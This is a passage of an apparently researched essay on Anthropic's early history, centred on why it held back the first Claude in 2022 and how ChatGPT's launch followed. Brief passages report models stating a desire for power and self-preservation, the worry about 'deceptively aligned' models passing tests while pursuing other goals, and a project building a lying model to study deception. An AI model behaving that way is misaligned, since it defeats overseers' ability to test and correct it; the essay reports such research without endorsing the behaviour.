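Here $h$ is the compressed version and $x'$ is the reconstruction. The network learns the numbers in $W$ and $b$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one case the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually active together, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. The features overlapped and interfered with one another a little, but they were so rarely active together that this harmed the reconstruction less than losing a feature would have.

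Elhage and colleagues used the term *superposition* for a network holding more ideas than it has neurons, which means nobody can read its contents by checking neurons one at a time. They said it was very unclear how much of what they found in their toy model would carry over to real networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) later used the toy model to test a way of measuring superposition, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) used it to study how superposition develops.

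The abstract presents this as a problem for interpretability and doesn't mention catastrophe. Anthropic explained the connection in Core Views, where it said it hoped interpretability might one day reveal whether a model was "deceptively aligned", meaning that it behaved well in tests while pursuing other goals. The company thought it would be nearly impossible to tell such a model from a safe one by other methods, since both could pass every test.

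*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) used language models to write test questions for other language models. This kind of testing can cover attitudes as well as skills, by asking a model what it would like or how it would act. By March 2023 Anthropic was listing "a stated desire for power" among the ways models had recently departed from their makers' intentions, and self-preservation among the surprising behaviours language models had shown.

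A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. If someone asks it whether it minds being shut down, it may just continue the story. In Core Views, Anthropic itself asked whether a worrying answer was a harmless repetition of training text or part of how the model behaved as an assistant in many situations. The company was working on ways to trace a model's answers back to the text that had shaped them. Until that worked, a model's stated wish for power was a reason to investigate further, but poor evidence that the model would actually seek power.

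### What Anthropic published and what it held back

In Core Views, Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It distinguished this work from two kinds of alignment research. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to make models behave better, such as RLHF and Constitutional AI. "Alignment science" checks whether those methods work, through red teaming and interpretability, for example.

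Outsiders can judge only the published papers, which would to some extent help someone build a stronger model. Askell and colleagues gave the shapes of their models, the amount of training text and a rough account of what was in it. They also compared several training methods to see which improved fastest as models grew, and admitted that this comparison might help others improve AI "without regard for safety". They published it anyway because they thought safety researchers needed to understand how these systems work.

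RLHF is the harder case, because it turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that people will pay for. Critics could say that Anthropic withheld its capabilities research while teaching its rivals how to make better chatbots. The company's own results support this criticism. Bai and colleagues wrote that their methods "actually enhance the capabilities of large models" and that the resulting models would be easier to use and release. They also described the procedure in detail and put their helpfulness data online. Work that makes models better at almost every task looks a lot like capabilities research as Core Views defines it.

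Anthropic's rivals may not have learned much from its papers. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown had helped publish the basic method of RLHF in 2017, while they were at OpenAI. By April 2022, OpenAI had also described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained in a similar way, and Google had used human ratings to improve its chatbot LaMDA. Both companies worked with larger models than Anthropic's. OpenAI, which released ChatGPT that November, almost certainly didn't need Anthropic's papers to learn the method. The papers did add harmlessness training, weekly updates and good evidence that large models lose little or no ability from the training. New laboratories with no data of their own probably gained the most.

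Anthropic replied in Core Views that RLHF was safety research, and gave three reasons. Later safety methods, including Constitutional AI and tests written by AI, could not have existed without it. RLHF makes models more honest and easier to correct, so they can help with alignment research. And if safety work also makes models more valuable, other companies have a reason to invest in it.

The first reason is strong, since Constitutional AI did begin with models trained by RLHF. But all three reasons are about whether RLHF helps safety, and it could do that while also speeding up the race, as critics complain. The third reason even depends on RLHF being good for business. In practice, Anthropic seems to have sorted its research by intended purpose, but a rival could use a paper for a different one.

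Anthropic's researchers were not entirely consistent about the risk of releasing alignment data. Bai and colleagues argued that developers should share the data they use for alignment. Language models could do harm, they wrote, but "no such argument can be made for alignment data". In the next section they warned that anyone could reverse the training to produce a harmful system. When the company published its red-teaming attacks five months later, Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that the data could be used to produce such a system. They had asked academics and people at three other companies for advice, and most thought that releasing it would do more good than harm. They still felt they had made the decision "in a vacuum", and wanted a neutral forum where developers could discuss such choices.

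## Why did Anthropic not release the first Claude?

Anthropic worried about showing people powerful AI as well as about publishing how to build it. In Core Views, after explaining why it didn't publish most of its capabilities research, Anthropic wrote that it also tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It gave the first Claude as an example. Anthropic had trained the model in spring 2022 and chose to "prioritize using it for safety research" instead of releasing it. By the time it published Core Views, it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best systems that outsiders could use or read about had become smaller.

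This passage, from March 2023, is the earliest official explanation. It implies that Claude was better in 2022 than anything the public could use. Releasing it then might have shown other companies and their investors that a chatbot this good was possible. By March 2023, ChatGPT had been out for more than three months and had already shown them this. On this reasoning, the right time to release Claude depended on what other companies had released, and could come even if Claude had not become any safer.

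The timing also fits the trade-off that Anthropic described elsewhere in the essay. It didn't want to speed up dangerous technology, but it also didn't want the most careful researchers to be left working on outdated systems. A company that builds a strong model and waits for others to release something similar can claim to have avoided both.

Later accounts put more weight on reasons this passage leaves out. Anthropic did not write there that it thought Claude was unsafe, or that it feared releasing Claude might start a race, although it warned in the same essay that rapid progress could lead to "competitive races" between companies or countries. The word "prioritize" is also curious, because researchers can study a model while the public uses it. A company has to choose between the two only if it is short of something, such as staff or computer chips.

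### When did Anthropic train it?

The accounts disagree about the date. Core Views gives it as spring 2022. According to Perrigo, Anthropic had "just finished training" the chatbot in the summer of 2022, when Dario Amodei had to decide whether to release it, and ChatGPT came out about three months later. That puts the decision around the end of August.

Tom Brown, the co-founder who runs Anthropic's computing, gave a third version in Y Combinator's video interview *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025). According to a machine transcript on InfoCaptor, he said the company had a version of Claude running inside Slack, the workplace messaging program, "maybe nine months" before ChatGPT, which would be about the start of March 2022. A moment later, the transcript gives the same period as summer 2022.

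These dates may refer to different stages of the work. Training a chatbot like Claude doesn't end on a single day. In its RLHF work, Anthropic had made new versions of its assistants about once a week. An early version could have been answering staff on Slack in March, and a much better one could have impressed them in August. Or someone may have misremembered. Brown was looking back more than three years and said "maybe", while Anthropic wrote Core Views within a year of the event and could check its own records. Spring is therefore the safest date for the training, though Core Views gives no date for the decision.

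If Claude was usable by the end of spring, Anthropic held it back for at least six months before ChatGPT appeared, about twice as long as in Perrigo's account.

### The argument inside the company

In Perrigo's account, the team was in awe of the new chatbot, and Amodei knew that releasing it could bring Anthropic fame and fortune. But he worried about the consequences and chose to keep testing its safety internally.

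Singh describes a debate among the staff on Slack. Some employees wanted to wait because they worried that Claude might succeed, which would give other laboratories a strong reason to rush out their own chatbots, perhaps with less testing. Amodei shared this worry enough to hold Claude back.

Fear of a race seems to have mattered more to the timing of Claude's release than doubts about the model's own safety. Anthropic launched Claude after ChatGPT. In Core Views, it gave the smaller gap with other systems as the reason and did not mention a test that Claude had passed. If Anthropic had mainly doubted that Claude was safe, it should have released the model once the tests were good enough, whereas fear of a race was a reason to keep even a perfectly safe Claude private until a race had started anyway. The researchers could also use the extra months for testing.

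When Amodei decided whether to release Claude in the summer of 2022, he probably had no formal test to apply and had to rely on judgement. In Anthropic's 2024 video of its founders in conversation, one of them says the company first discussed written safety thresholds in late 2022, with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They considered limiting the size of models until researchers had solved certain safety problems, but then preferred a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and stricter safeguards. This became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In March 2023 the company was still only planning to make public commitments of this kind.

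Brown remembers more confusion than the other accounts suggest. He said the founders did not know whether they wanted to launch Claude as a product, or whether a launch "would be good for the world". They had not thought much about their "theory of impact", meaning how the company's work would lead to a better outcome. Brown described a period of hesitation rather than the moment of decision in Perrigo's story. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chief executive may remember making a hard choice during months that the colleague who ran the computers remembers as having no clear plan.

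The founders had faced a similar question at OpenAI, which released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. In the 2024 video, one founder recalled using GPT-2 to write fake news articles and messaging Amodei that the policy implications could be huge. Another called the GPT-2 launch a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing" that they had done together. This experience makes it more plausible that they would treat the release of Claude as a safety question. But the GPT-2 case was different because OpenAI told the public it was holding the model back, and it mainly feared what people would do with the model, not how other developers would react to it.

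### What the founders said in 2026

Amodei gave his clearest explanation in February 2026 on *WTF Is*, a podcast hosted by the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath. The broadcaster NDTV quoted him as saying that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT and worried that releasing it would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. The company waited until someone else released a chatbot, then decided that the race had begun and it could release its own. He thought the world had probably "gained a few months".

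In this version, Anthropic wanted time for AI development in general, not only for the further testing of one chatbot that Perrigo describes. This account also fits the explanation in Core Views quite well, because in both a rival's progress made releasing Claude acceptable.

Amodei called the episode a "one-time overhang". In AI, an overhang usually means an existing ability that nobody has used yet. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) took him to mean that the delay gained time, while NDTV took him to mean that Anthropic briefly had an advantage. That advantage may have been small, since Amodei also said that "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful the models were. Claude may have been ahead of anything the public could use, but not far ahead of what other laboratories had in private.

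He added that the story was "public" and "well documented". Core Views does document that Anthropic had the model and held it back, but the evidence that Anthropic feared starting an arms race is mostly what the founders said later.

Amodei also said that the choice was "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. In Perrigo's account, Amodei knew in 2022 that a launch could make the company rich, but according to Brown's interview, they did not know before ChatGPT that a chatbot would be such a big deal. The founders may therefore not have realized how much they were giving up. They could still have feared starting a race, because Anthropic could have expected Claude to alarm other laboratories without expecting millions of people to use it.

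Even if Anthropic had launched first, it might have lost the consumer market to OpenAI, because it had so little interest in making its own consumer product. Brown said that for its first years as a business the company bet entirely on its API, which lets other companies build Claude into their software. Anthropic's founders doubted that they could guess the best products better than thousands of start-ups could. According to Brown, it was not clear that Anthropic would succeed until Claude 3.5 proved popular with programmers in 2024.

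Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. Singh writes that the founders have told investors they are prepared to make one decision again, apparently the decision to hold Claude back. If so, they had become more confident since two years earlier, when Amodei told TIME only that "I suspect it was the right thing to do".

The founders had a reason to present the decision well. They were asking investors to accept a structure in which the founders together control just over half of the shareholder vote on most matters, so anyone buying the shares was relying heavily on their judgement. By saying they gave up money for safety, the founders warn investors that they might do it again, and they also look principled. Investors can sue a company over false facts in a prospectus, but they would find it very hard to prove that the founders would not really repeat a past decision.

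Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI companies, read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found it much less bold. He concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. If he is right, the founders' loyalty to a decision they made in 2022, when Anthropic had no product on sale and no customers, is a poor guide to what they would do now.

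### Who could use Claude before March 2023?

The public could not sign up for Claude or buy access to it in 2022, but at least one outside organization could use it, apparently before ChatGPT came out. When Brown mentioned the Slack version, one of his interviewers remembered Y Combinator having it in its own Slack.

Anything shared with Y Combinator was unlikely to stay secret, because it is at the centre of a large network of technology founders and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been its president until 2019. Anthropic does not seem to have tried very hard to hide Claude's existence from people in the industry. It held back a public release, the step that might have put pressure on other companies to launch their own products.

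Senators had also seen a sample of an Anthropic model's writing in Jack Clark's September 2022 testimony. But people could read a model's writing, or chat with it on Slack, without learning that its makers thought a release could be dangerous. There is no good evidence that Anthropic explained the decision to anyone outside the company in 2022, though its founders may have done so privately. According to Singh, hardly anyone outside the AI business had heard of the chatbot when FTX collapsed that November.

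The next users were business partners. Singh reports that by March 2023 a handful of companies had been testing Claude for months. They included the question-and-answer site Quora, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. These companies already had customers, so Claude could help people with tasks they were already doing there, such as writing a document in Notion, and they would not have to look for a new chatbot. Anthropic could choose who saw the model and learn from how they used it.

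These tests probably began in December 2022 or later, which would fit Amodei's account. Singh mentions the partners after describing ChatGPT's release on 30 November, and Brown said that Anthropic's first product came after ChatGPT. But "for months" leaves some doubt. If partners had Claude before ChatGPT's release, Anthropic was already preparing to sell it while, by Amodei's account, it was still waiting for someone else to go first.

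Even Claude's formal introduction in March 2023 was cautious compared with OpenAI's. Brown said the API came first and Claude's public website followed later. Anthropic gave access first to its own staff, then to a few outsiders, selected companies, paying developers, and finally anyone with a web browser.

### Could Anthropic have launched Claude in 2022?

Another, more ordinary explanation is that a research company of about 50 people was not ready to run a popular chatbot. Brown said the founders did not know at first whether they would make a product at all. In the 2024 video, one of the founders recalled arguing for a long time that they should set up a non-profit and concentrate on safety research.

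Brown's two main projects in Anthropic's first year were building the systems needed to train a model and getting the chips to do it. Serving a model to the public is a separate job. A set of chips has to run the whole model to answer each question, and the company has to handle thousands of requests at once, keep the service running when demand jumps, and limit how much each person uses. Chips that are answering the public's questions are not available for research or for training the next model.

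Brown later said that Anthropic would not have had the equipment and software to serve Claude if it had tried to launch. The founders were unsure about launching, he said, so they "hesitated for too long" before building this infrastructure. It was his own area of work, and he called it a lesson for himself. An admission like this is more believable than a story in which the speaker was right all along, although Anthropic also benefits when people hear that its doubts were about the good of the world.

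If Brown is right, the founders' doubts partly caused the practical problem. They were not sure that a launch would do good, so they did not prepare for one. By the time Claude impressed them, the shortage would have prevented a wide launch, even if they had changed their minds in August. The shortage also makes the sacrifice Amodei described look smaller, because the company could not have had a success on ChatGPT's scale that summer. But it could probably have opened Claude to a limited number of users, since it was already running the model for Y Combinator.

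Anthropic had announced its Series B in April, so money was probably not the main obstacle by then. But setting up computers and training staff takes time. A public chatbot also needs a trust and safety team to watch for misuse and stop it. The founders knew this, since Daniela Amodei had run such teams at the payments company Stripe and, after GPT-3, had told her colleagues at OpenAI that they might want one too.

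Claude may also have behaved too badly to release to the public. By August 2022, around the time of the decision, Anthropic's papers had reported harmful replies from its chatbots and a training method that could reward confident mistakes. These models were not necessarily the first Claude, but Anthropic had made them by similar methods and had good reason to keep testing. However, Anthropic was willing to let outsiders use Claude on Slack, and the founders' explanations do not mention a specific fault that they had to fix before the launch. Poor behaviour probably made them more hesitant, but it is hard to show that it was the deciding reason.

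### What evidence survives from 2022?

Nearly all the direct evidence about Anthropic's reasons comes from its founders or from journalists writing after ChatGPT's release. By then it was clear how popular a chatbot could be, so a company that had kept one private could look either foolish or far-sighted. The founders had an interest in looking far-sighted, and the story became simpler over time. In 2023 the company said it had prioritized research. By 2026 Amodei was describing a deliberate and costly attempt to avoid an arms race.

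In February 2022, however, before or around the time they trained Claude, Anthropic's researchers had already warned of a rush to build and release large models, so he did not invent the worry afterwards. Singh attributes a similar fear to the staff a few months later. Evidence from the same period also supports the practical explanation. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in March 2022, the Amodeis were looking for engineers, and the host described the company's commercial plans as something for later.

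These sources show what people at Anthropic believed and what the company lacked, but they do not mention a decision to hold back a chatbot. Together with Brown's interview, they suggest that the founders really were afraid of setting off a race and were also unprepared for a launch. The founders probably never had to choose between their principles and a product that was ready to release.

Anthropic's Slack messages may be better evidence. Brown said that everything at the company happened on Slack, mostly in channels that all the staff could read. If Anthropic has kept its messages from the summer of 2022, it has a dated record of who wanted to release Claude, who did not, and what reasons they gave before ChatGPT came out.

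## Did holding Claude back slow the race?

Dario Amodei estimates that holding Claude back probably gained the world a few months, but nobody can observe a 2022 in which Anthropic released it. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT after hearing about Anthropic's chatbot. If they are right, Claude helped start the race even though Anthropic kept it private.

### What the founders feared

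As Amodei and Singh describe it, the worry was about a chain of events:

1. Anthropic releases Claude, and the public sees how good a chatbot can be.
2. Other laboratories decide that they cannot afford to wait.
3. They bring forward their own chatbots.
4. To save time, they test those chatbots less than they had planned.

OpenAI, rather than Anthropic, later set off much of this chain by releasing ChatGPT. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a reprint of a February 2023 New York Times article, reports that ChatGPT gained more than 30 million users in its first two months. In that time, Google declared a "code red" and sped up many of its AI products, Microsoft planned to put OpenAI's technology into Bing, and the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a similar chatbot for March.

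The evidence for the last step, less testing, is weaker. In October 2023, Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper called *Decoding Intentions*. The paper referred to the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. That is an informed judgement, but it does not show how many weeks of testing any company dropped.

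Claude might also have drawn little interest if Anthropic had released it. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot earlier in 2022, and it flopped. Meta withdrew another language model, Galactica, after three days. OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT's success. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a betting pool among employees on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. If Claude had been released and flopped, rivals would have had little reason to hurry, so holding it back would have gained the world no time.

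### How many months?

Anthropic held Claude back for between three and nine months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, depending on which account of its training is right. The wait was nine months if Claude was usable at the start of March, six if it was ready at the end of May (the latest date that fits "spring"), and three if it was ready only at the end of August.

These figures are upper limits on the time gained because, by Tom Brown's account, Anthropic was not equipped to serve the public. Three months of preparation, for example, would reduce the gain to three to six months if Claude was ready in spring, and to nothing if it was ready in late summer. Amodei's "few months" is a reasonable estimate for the spring date but a generous one for late summer.

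Anthropic could use the time for research. At the weekly pace of its earlier RLHF work, it could complete about 13 rounds of improvement in three months or about 39 in nine.

OpenAI may have made better use of the time. It spent months of 2022 testing and adjusting GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. If Claude's release had started a race that spring or summer, OpenAI might have cut that testing short. This is the strongest argument for the delay, but it depends on a guess about what OpenAI would have done.

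Schools and governments could do little with the extra months, since hardly anyone there knew that Claude existed. When ChatGPT appeared, school districts including New York City's banned it to stop students from using it to write their homework. They might have planned for this if Anthropic had explained in the summer what its chatbot could do. But that would also have alerted rivals, so Anthropic could not easily warn the public without risking a race.

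Laboratories kept building stronger models in private while Claude was unreleased, so any time gained was mostly a delay in public competition. Core Views describes tenfold yearly growth in the computing power used to train the largest models, which is a factor of about 1.8 over three months and 5.6 over nine. A delay of three to nine months would also be short, at 2.5 to 7.5 per cent of the ten years in Anthropic's forecast for human-level AI.

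### Why did OpenAI launch ChatGPT in November?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Then, in mid-November 2022, an executive told staff to release a free chatbot in two weeks, using an older model and the working name "Chat with GPT-3.5". The staff updated a chatbot they had already built but not released, and launched it 13 days later. According to the New York Times article, the plan changed because some executives feared that rivals might upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out, and because they thought feedback from users would help them improve the new model. The article does not name the rivals.

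Forbes gave a somewhat different account the same month, quoted in Willison (2025). It reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields. The company returned to the chatbot in November, after those tools failed to catch on internally and while products such as the image generator Stable Diffusion were drawing attention to AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that nobody there had been especially taken with the chatbot.

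After Anthropic published Core Views, one reader suggested in an online discussion that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and was very impressed. This was his best guess, but he gave it only about a 30 per cent chance because there were many other possible explanations.

Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) gave this idea considerable support. Four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Sam Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. A longer version of the story, published by Inside Retail, dates the rumours about Anthropic's chatbot to mid-November. OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. One of the four recalled that the staff suddenly had two weeks to get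 a chatbot out.

The longer version also weakens part of the reader's guess, because some OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant" and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was separately building a chat interface. OpenAI therefore did not need Claude to get the idea of a chatbot. Rumours about Claude are much more likely to have affected the launch date. Reuters reports only that people at OpenAI had heard about the project, not that anyone there had used Claude or been impressed by it.

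All four of Reuters' sources are anonymous and were recalling events from more than three years earlier. Some of them may also have spoken to The New York Times in 2023, in which case the two reports are not fully independent. Still, the Times account, published about two months after the launch, already included the mid-November order, the two-week deadline and the fear of rivals. Neither company has an obvious reason to invent the part about Anthropic, since it makes OpenAI look reactive and undermines Anthropic's claim to have slowed the race.

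The fear that a rival was about to launch explains the two-week deadline better than the other explanations do, though they can also be true. Disappointment with the specialised tools explains why OpenAI had people free to return to the chatbot. The wish for feedback explains some of the hurry, because feedback would help most if it arrived before GPT-4 was finished.

OpenAI also had ways to hear about Claude. Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, apparently had access to it through Slack before ChatGPT came out, and many of Anthropic's staff had once worked at OpenAI. We don't know how the rumour reached OpenAI. If it came from people Anthropic had allowed to try Claude, Anthropic could have prevented it by giving nobody outside the company access.

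### Restraint and pressure

In the same online discussion, another reader replied that OpenAI may have felt pressure from Anthropic and Anthropic may still have shown restraint. He ranked a laboratory's choices by how much each speeds up AI development. Not building a model speeds it up least, followed by building one in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it to customers. Anthropic's conduct in 2022 falls in the middle of this ranking. The reader also argued that OpenAI was responsible for its decision to launch ChatGPT, and that the wave of excitement would have come later if OpenAI had waited.

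The first reader accepted the distinction but pointed out that an action can be very bad even when there are worse ones. His objection is important because Anthropic usually compares the delay with an early release. A critic may prefer to compare it with never having built Claude, or with having kept it secret. The choice of comparison changes the answer:

| What Anthropic might have done | When the public race might have begun | Compared with 30 November 2022 |
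|---|---|---|
| Release Claude in spring 2022 | March to May 2022 | 6 to 9 months earlier |
| Release Claude at the end of August 2022 | August 2022 | 3 months earlier |
| Keep Claude secret from OpenAI, or never build it | March 2023 | 3 to 4 months later |

The first two rows assume that Anthropic could have launched immediately and that Claude would have been a hit. The third assumes that rumours about Claude caused OpenAI's change of plan, that OpenAI would otherwise have kept to March, and that no other company would have gone first. These assumptions are uncertain, but if the summer date is right, not releasing Claude delayed the race by up to three months, and building it may have brought the race forward by about as much.

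The third row also limits how much harm rumours about Claude could have done. OpenAI was going to release GPT-4 and a chatbot in early 2023 whatever Anthropic did, so the rumours could have sped up the race by only a few months. They do not seem to have hurried GPT-4, which OpenAI still released in March 2023. The larger effect may have been on Google and the other companies that began to rush in December rather than the following spring.

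Anthropic's founders would probably answer that without Claude, the world would have lacked Anthropic's safety research, much of which needed a large model. This is a fair reply to anyone who says they should never have built Claude, but not to the complaint that they let others find out about it, since the company could have done the same research in secret.

We can establish roughly how long Anthropic waited and, with less confidence, why OpenAI stopped waiting, but not whether those months made AI any safer. To judge that, we would need to know which tests a laboratory completed in 2022 that it would otherwise have skipped, and whether those tests found anything that changed a later model. No company has published such a record. Even with one, the effect of a few months could easily be too small to distinguish from the effects of larger causes, such as the supply of chips or Microsoft's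 decision to invest $10 billion in OpenAI.

### What did the delay cost Anthropic?

Amodei says the delay was very expensive and probably gave away the lead in consumer AI. Anthropic does trail in that market. EMARKETER forecast in *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* that 5.4 per cent of internet users in the United States would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30 per cent for ChatGPT and 21.8 per cent for Google's Gemini.

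It is hard to say how much of this gap the delay caused. Google had no popular chatbot either when ChatGPT came out, yet Gemini's share is about four times Claude's. Google could promote its chatbot to the huge number of people who already used its search engine and phones, whereas Anthropic concentrated on selling to companies, which account for about 80 per cent of its business. With that focus, Anthropic would probably have trailed in the consumer market even if it had launched earlier.

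Anthropic recovered financially from holding Claude back, though it might have been worth even more if it had launched first. In February 2023, it was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million, about 3 per cent of the value of OpenAI's recent deal with Microsoft. Reuters estimates that Anthropic spent about three years catching up, until a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, turned the competition in its favour in late 2025. That December, Amodei said that perhaps the most likely outcome was for Anthropic's revenue to pass OpenAI's within a year (Fortune, 2026).

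The delay also improved Anthropic's reputation, at least among people who study AI policy. In *Decoding Intentions*, Toner and her co-authors praised it as a costly signal, an action that makes a promise believable because it requires a sacrifice. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they noted that Anthropic had waited until another company released a similarly capable product.

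Altman was displeased that Toner, a member of his own board, had praised a rival. He told her that the paper could cause problems, and later told OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her. The board fired him that November. Before he returned a few days later, directors spoke briefly with Amodei about merging the two companies and putting Amodei in charge. Toner's paper shows that at least one director admired the delay, but we don't know whether that admiration had anything to do with the offer.

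Anthropic could not have received this praise in 2022, when almost nobody knew that it had a chatbot to withhold. It began to benefit only after it described the decision in Core Views, when ChatGPT had already shown how much a chatbot could be worth. Toner and her co-authors wrote their paper well before Reuters reported that rumours about Claude had hurried ChatGPT's release. If that report is right, Anthropic helped cause the corner-cutting that they praised it for avoiding.

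## What reasons have the founders given for keeping quiet, and for stopping?

Anthropic's founders mostly explained their low profile after it had ended. The main exception was in March 2022, when Dario Amodei said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that he doubted the value of talking a lot about existential risk. The company gave its own reason a year later in Core Views. Amodei explained more from August 2023 onwards, as he went from being one of the less visible heads of AI companies to one of the most outspoken.

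### "Show, don't tell"

Anthropic wrote in Core Views that its motto had been "show, don't tell", and that it had focused on releasing safety research for the AI community. This meant publishing an experiment in which a chatbot misbehaves rather than an essay predicting that later chatbots will.

The founders had learned this caution before they started the company. In Anthropic's 2024 video, they recalled that AI researchers used to frown on ambitious claims, partly because of the "AI winter", when the field lost funding and respect after promising too much. To worry about safety, a researcher had to believe that AI could become very powerful, and colleagues could mistake that belief for arrogance. One founder said that in 2014 there were things "you couldn't say", and that the field took until about 2022 to get over this.

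To get around the problem, they wrote papers meant to earn other researchers' respect. Amodei and Chris Olah began *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while both worked at Google. They collected problems that most researchers would accept as reasonable and looked for credible co-authors at several institutions. One founder, who called the paper "almost a kind of political project", talked to about 20 people at Google Brain, the company's AI research group, to build support for publishing it. In hindsight, the founder thought that many of the problems were the wrong ones, but that the paper had helped persuade people that safety was worth taking seriously.

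This history makes the motto believable. The motto also applies to the whole company and fits the papers Anthropic kept publishing in 2021 and 2022. But Anthropic wrote it down in Core Views when the quiet was ending, and it explains only part of what happened. Anthropic's December 2021 paper on chatbots opened with a warning. The company could have put a similar warning in its next press release without giving up research for essays, but it didn't.

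The motto also fits badly with the decision to keep Claude private, because a working chatbot would have shown the public how fast AI was improving far better than a paper on toy networks could. Anthropic showed the public little of that progress and said little about it.

### The end of the quiet in 2023

When Anthropic spoke up in March 2023, 14 weeks after ChatGPT's release, it wrote that explaining its views and strategy felt "timely" because more people had become aware of AI progress. The company also wanted governments and private organisations to support AI safety research.

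Anthropic admitted that its expectations might sound "implausible or grandiose". It noted that almost everyone who had said their own work might be one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong, "often laughably so". The risk of ridicule was surely greater in 2021, when Anthropic was a few months old and had nothing to show sceptical readers, than in March 2023, when they could try ChatGPT and judge the claim for themselves.

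But Anthropic wrote in the same essay that people tend to be bad at recognizing exponential growth in its early phases. If so, waiting for people to notice had a drawback, because officials and schools most needed a warning before ChatGPT, when they were least likely to see the change coming themselves.

When Anthropic did speak, it was much franker than in its earlier announcements. It wrote that rapid progress could be catastrophic, either because AI systems pursued dangerous goals or because they made innocent mistakes where the stakes were high. It described three possible futures. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as RLHF are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic said its job in that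 case would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm".

Anthropic formally introduced Claude later that month. In May, Amodei and a handful of other executives went to the White House to advise President Biden, and Jack Clark was briefing members of Congress on AI risk (Roose, 2023, *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, The New York Times). One of the founders later paraphrased what officials had told them at a White House meeting that year as "We've got our eye on you guys".

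Roose's article was a sign of the change. Anthropic invited him to spend several weeks at its headquarters before the launch of Claude 2, the first version with a public chatbot. He had expected to hear about AI that tutors students and helps cure diseases, but wrote that the staff "were more interested in scaring me". One employee often had trouble falling asleep from worrying about AI. Another told him there was a 20 per cent chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within a decade. Jared Kaplan said some staff thought AI as capable as a college-educated person might be five to ten years away. Ben Mann, however, told him, "I'm actually not too concerned."

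Kaplan said the gloom was not intentional, and that many people arrived at Anthropic sceptical of long-term dangers but grew worried when they saw how quickly the models improved. That may be true of newer staff. But by Ivan Vendrov's account, some employees were already talking about existential risk over lunch in 2022, and the change in 2023 was that Anthropic let a reporter join them.

Other journalists visited Anthropic too. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) begins in a conference room there, where researcher Evan Hubinger describes a project to make an AI model that lies, so that the company can study deception. Amodei also gave an interview on stage at a Fortune conference that July.

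The same month, according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he told a Senate subcommittee that textbooks and search engines leave out certain steps in making biological weapons, and that AI tools could already fill in some of them. This warning was far more alarming than anything in Clark's written testimony ten months earlier, but it still followed the spirit of the old motto, because Anthropic had first worked with biosecurity experts to measure how much a language model could help a would-be bioterrorist.

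These dates fit strategic caution and the ordinary conduct of a young company about equally well. ChatGPT drew the world's attention to chatbots, so Anthropic could then add little to the excitement by talking about powerful AI. But ChatGPT also created a market and made reporters curious about the companies in it. Before then, Anthropic had nothing to sell and few reasons to seek publicity, and most of the public had no reason to ask about it. Amodei told Kahn (2025), Fortune's AI editor, that when the founders started they "didn't have any idea" how they would make money.

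The content of Anthropic's 2023 statements is more informative than their timing. An ordinary start-up launching a product would want press coverage, but it would not need to tell future customers that the technology might prove impossible to control. The founders evidently wanted people to hear about catastrophe, so indifference can't explain their earlier silence. They may have thought that talking was risky, or only that nobody would listen.

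The timing supports the fundraising explanation least. Anthropic raised money in 2021 and 2022, while it was quiet, and was reportedly trying to raise more in the weeks before it published Core Views. It needed investors throughout, so that need alone cannot explain the change.

### "Boring and low profile"

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, from August 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he was less public than other chief executives, since he didn't post on Twitter and did few podcasts. Amodei said he was "proud" of this and wanted people to see him as "boring and low profile".

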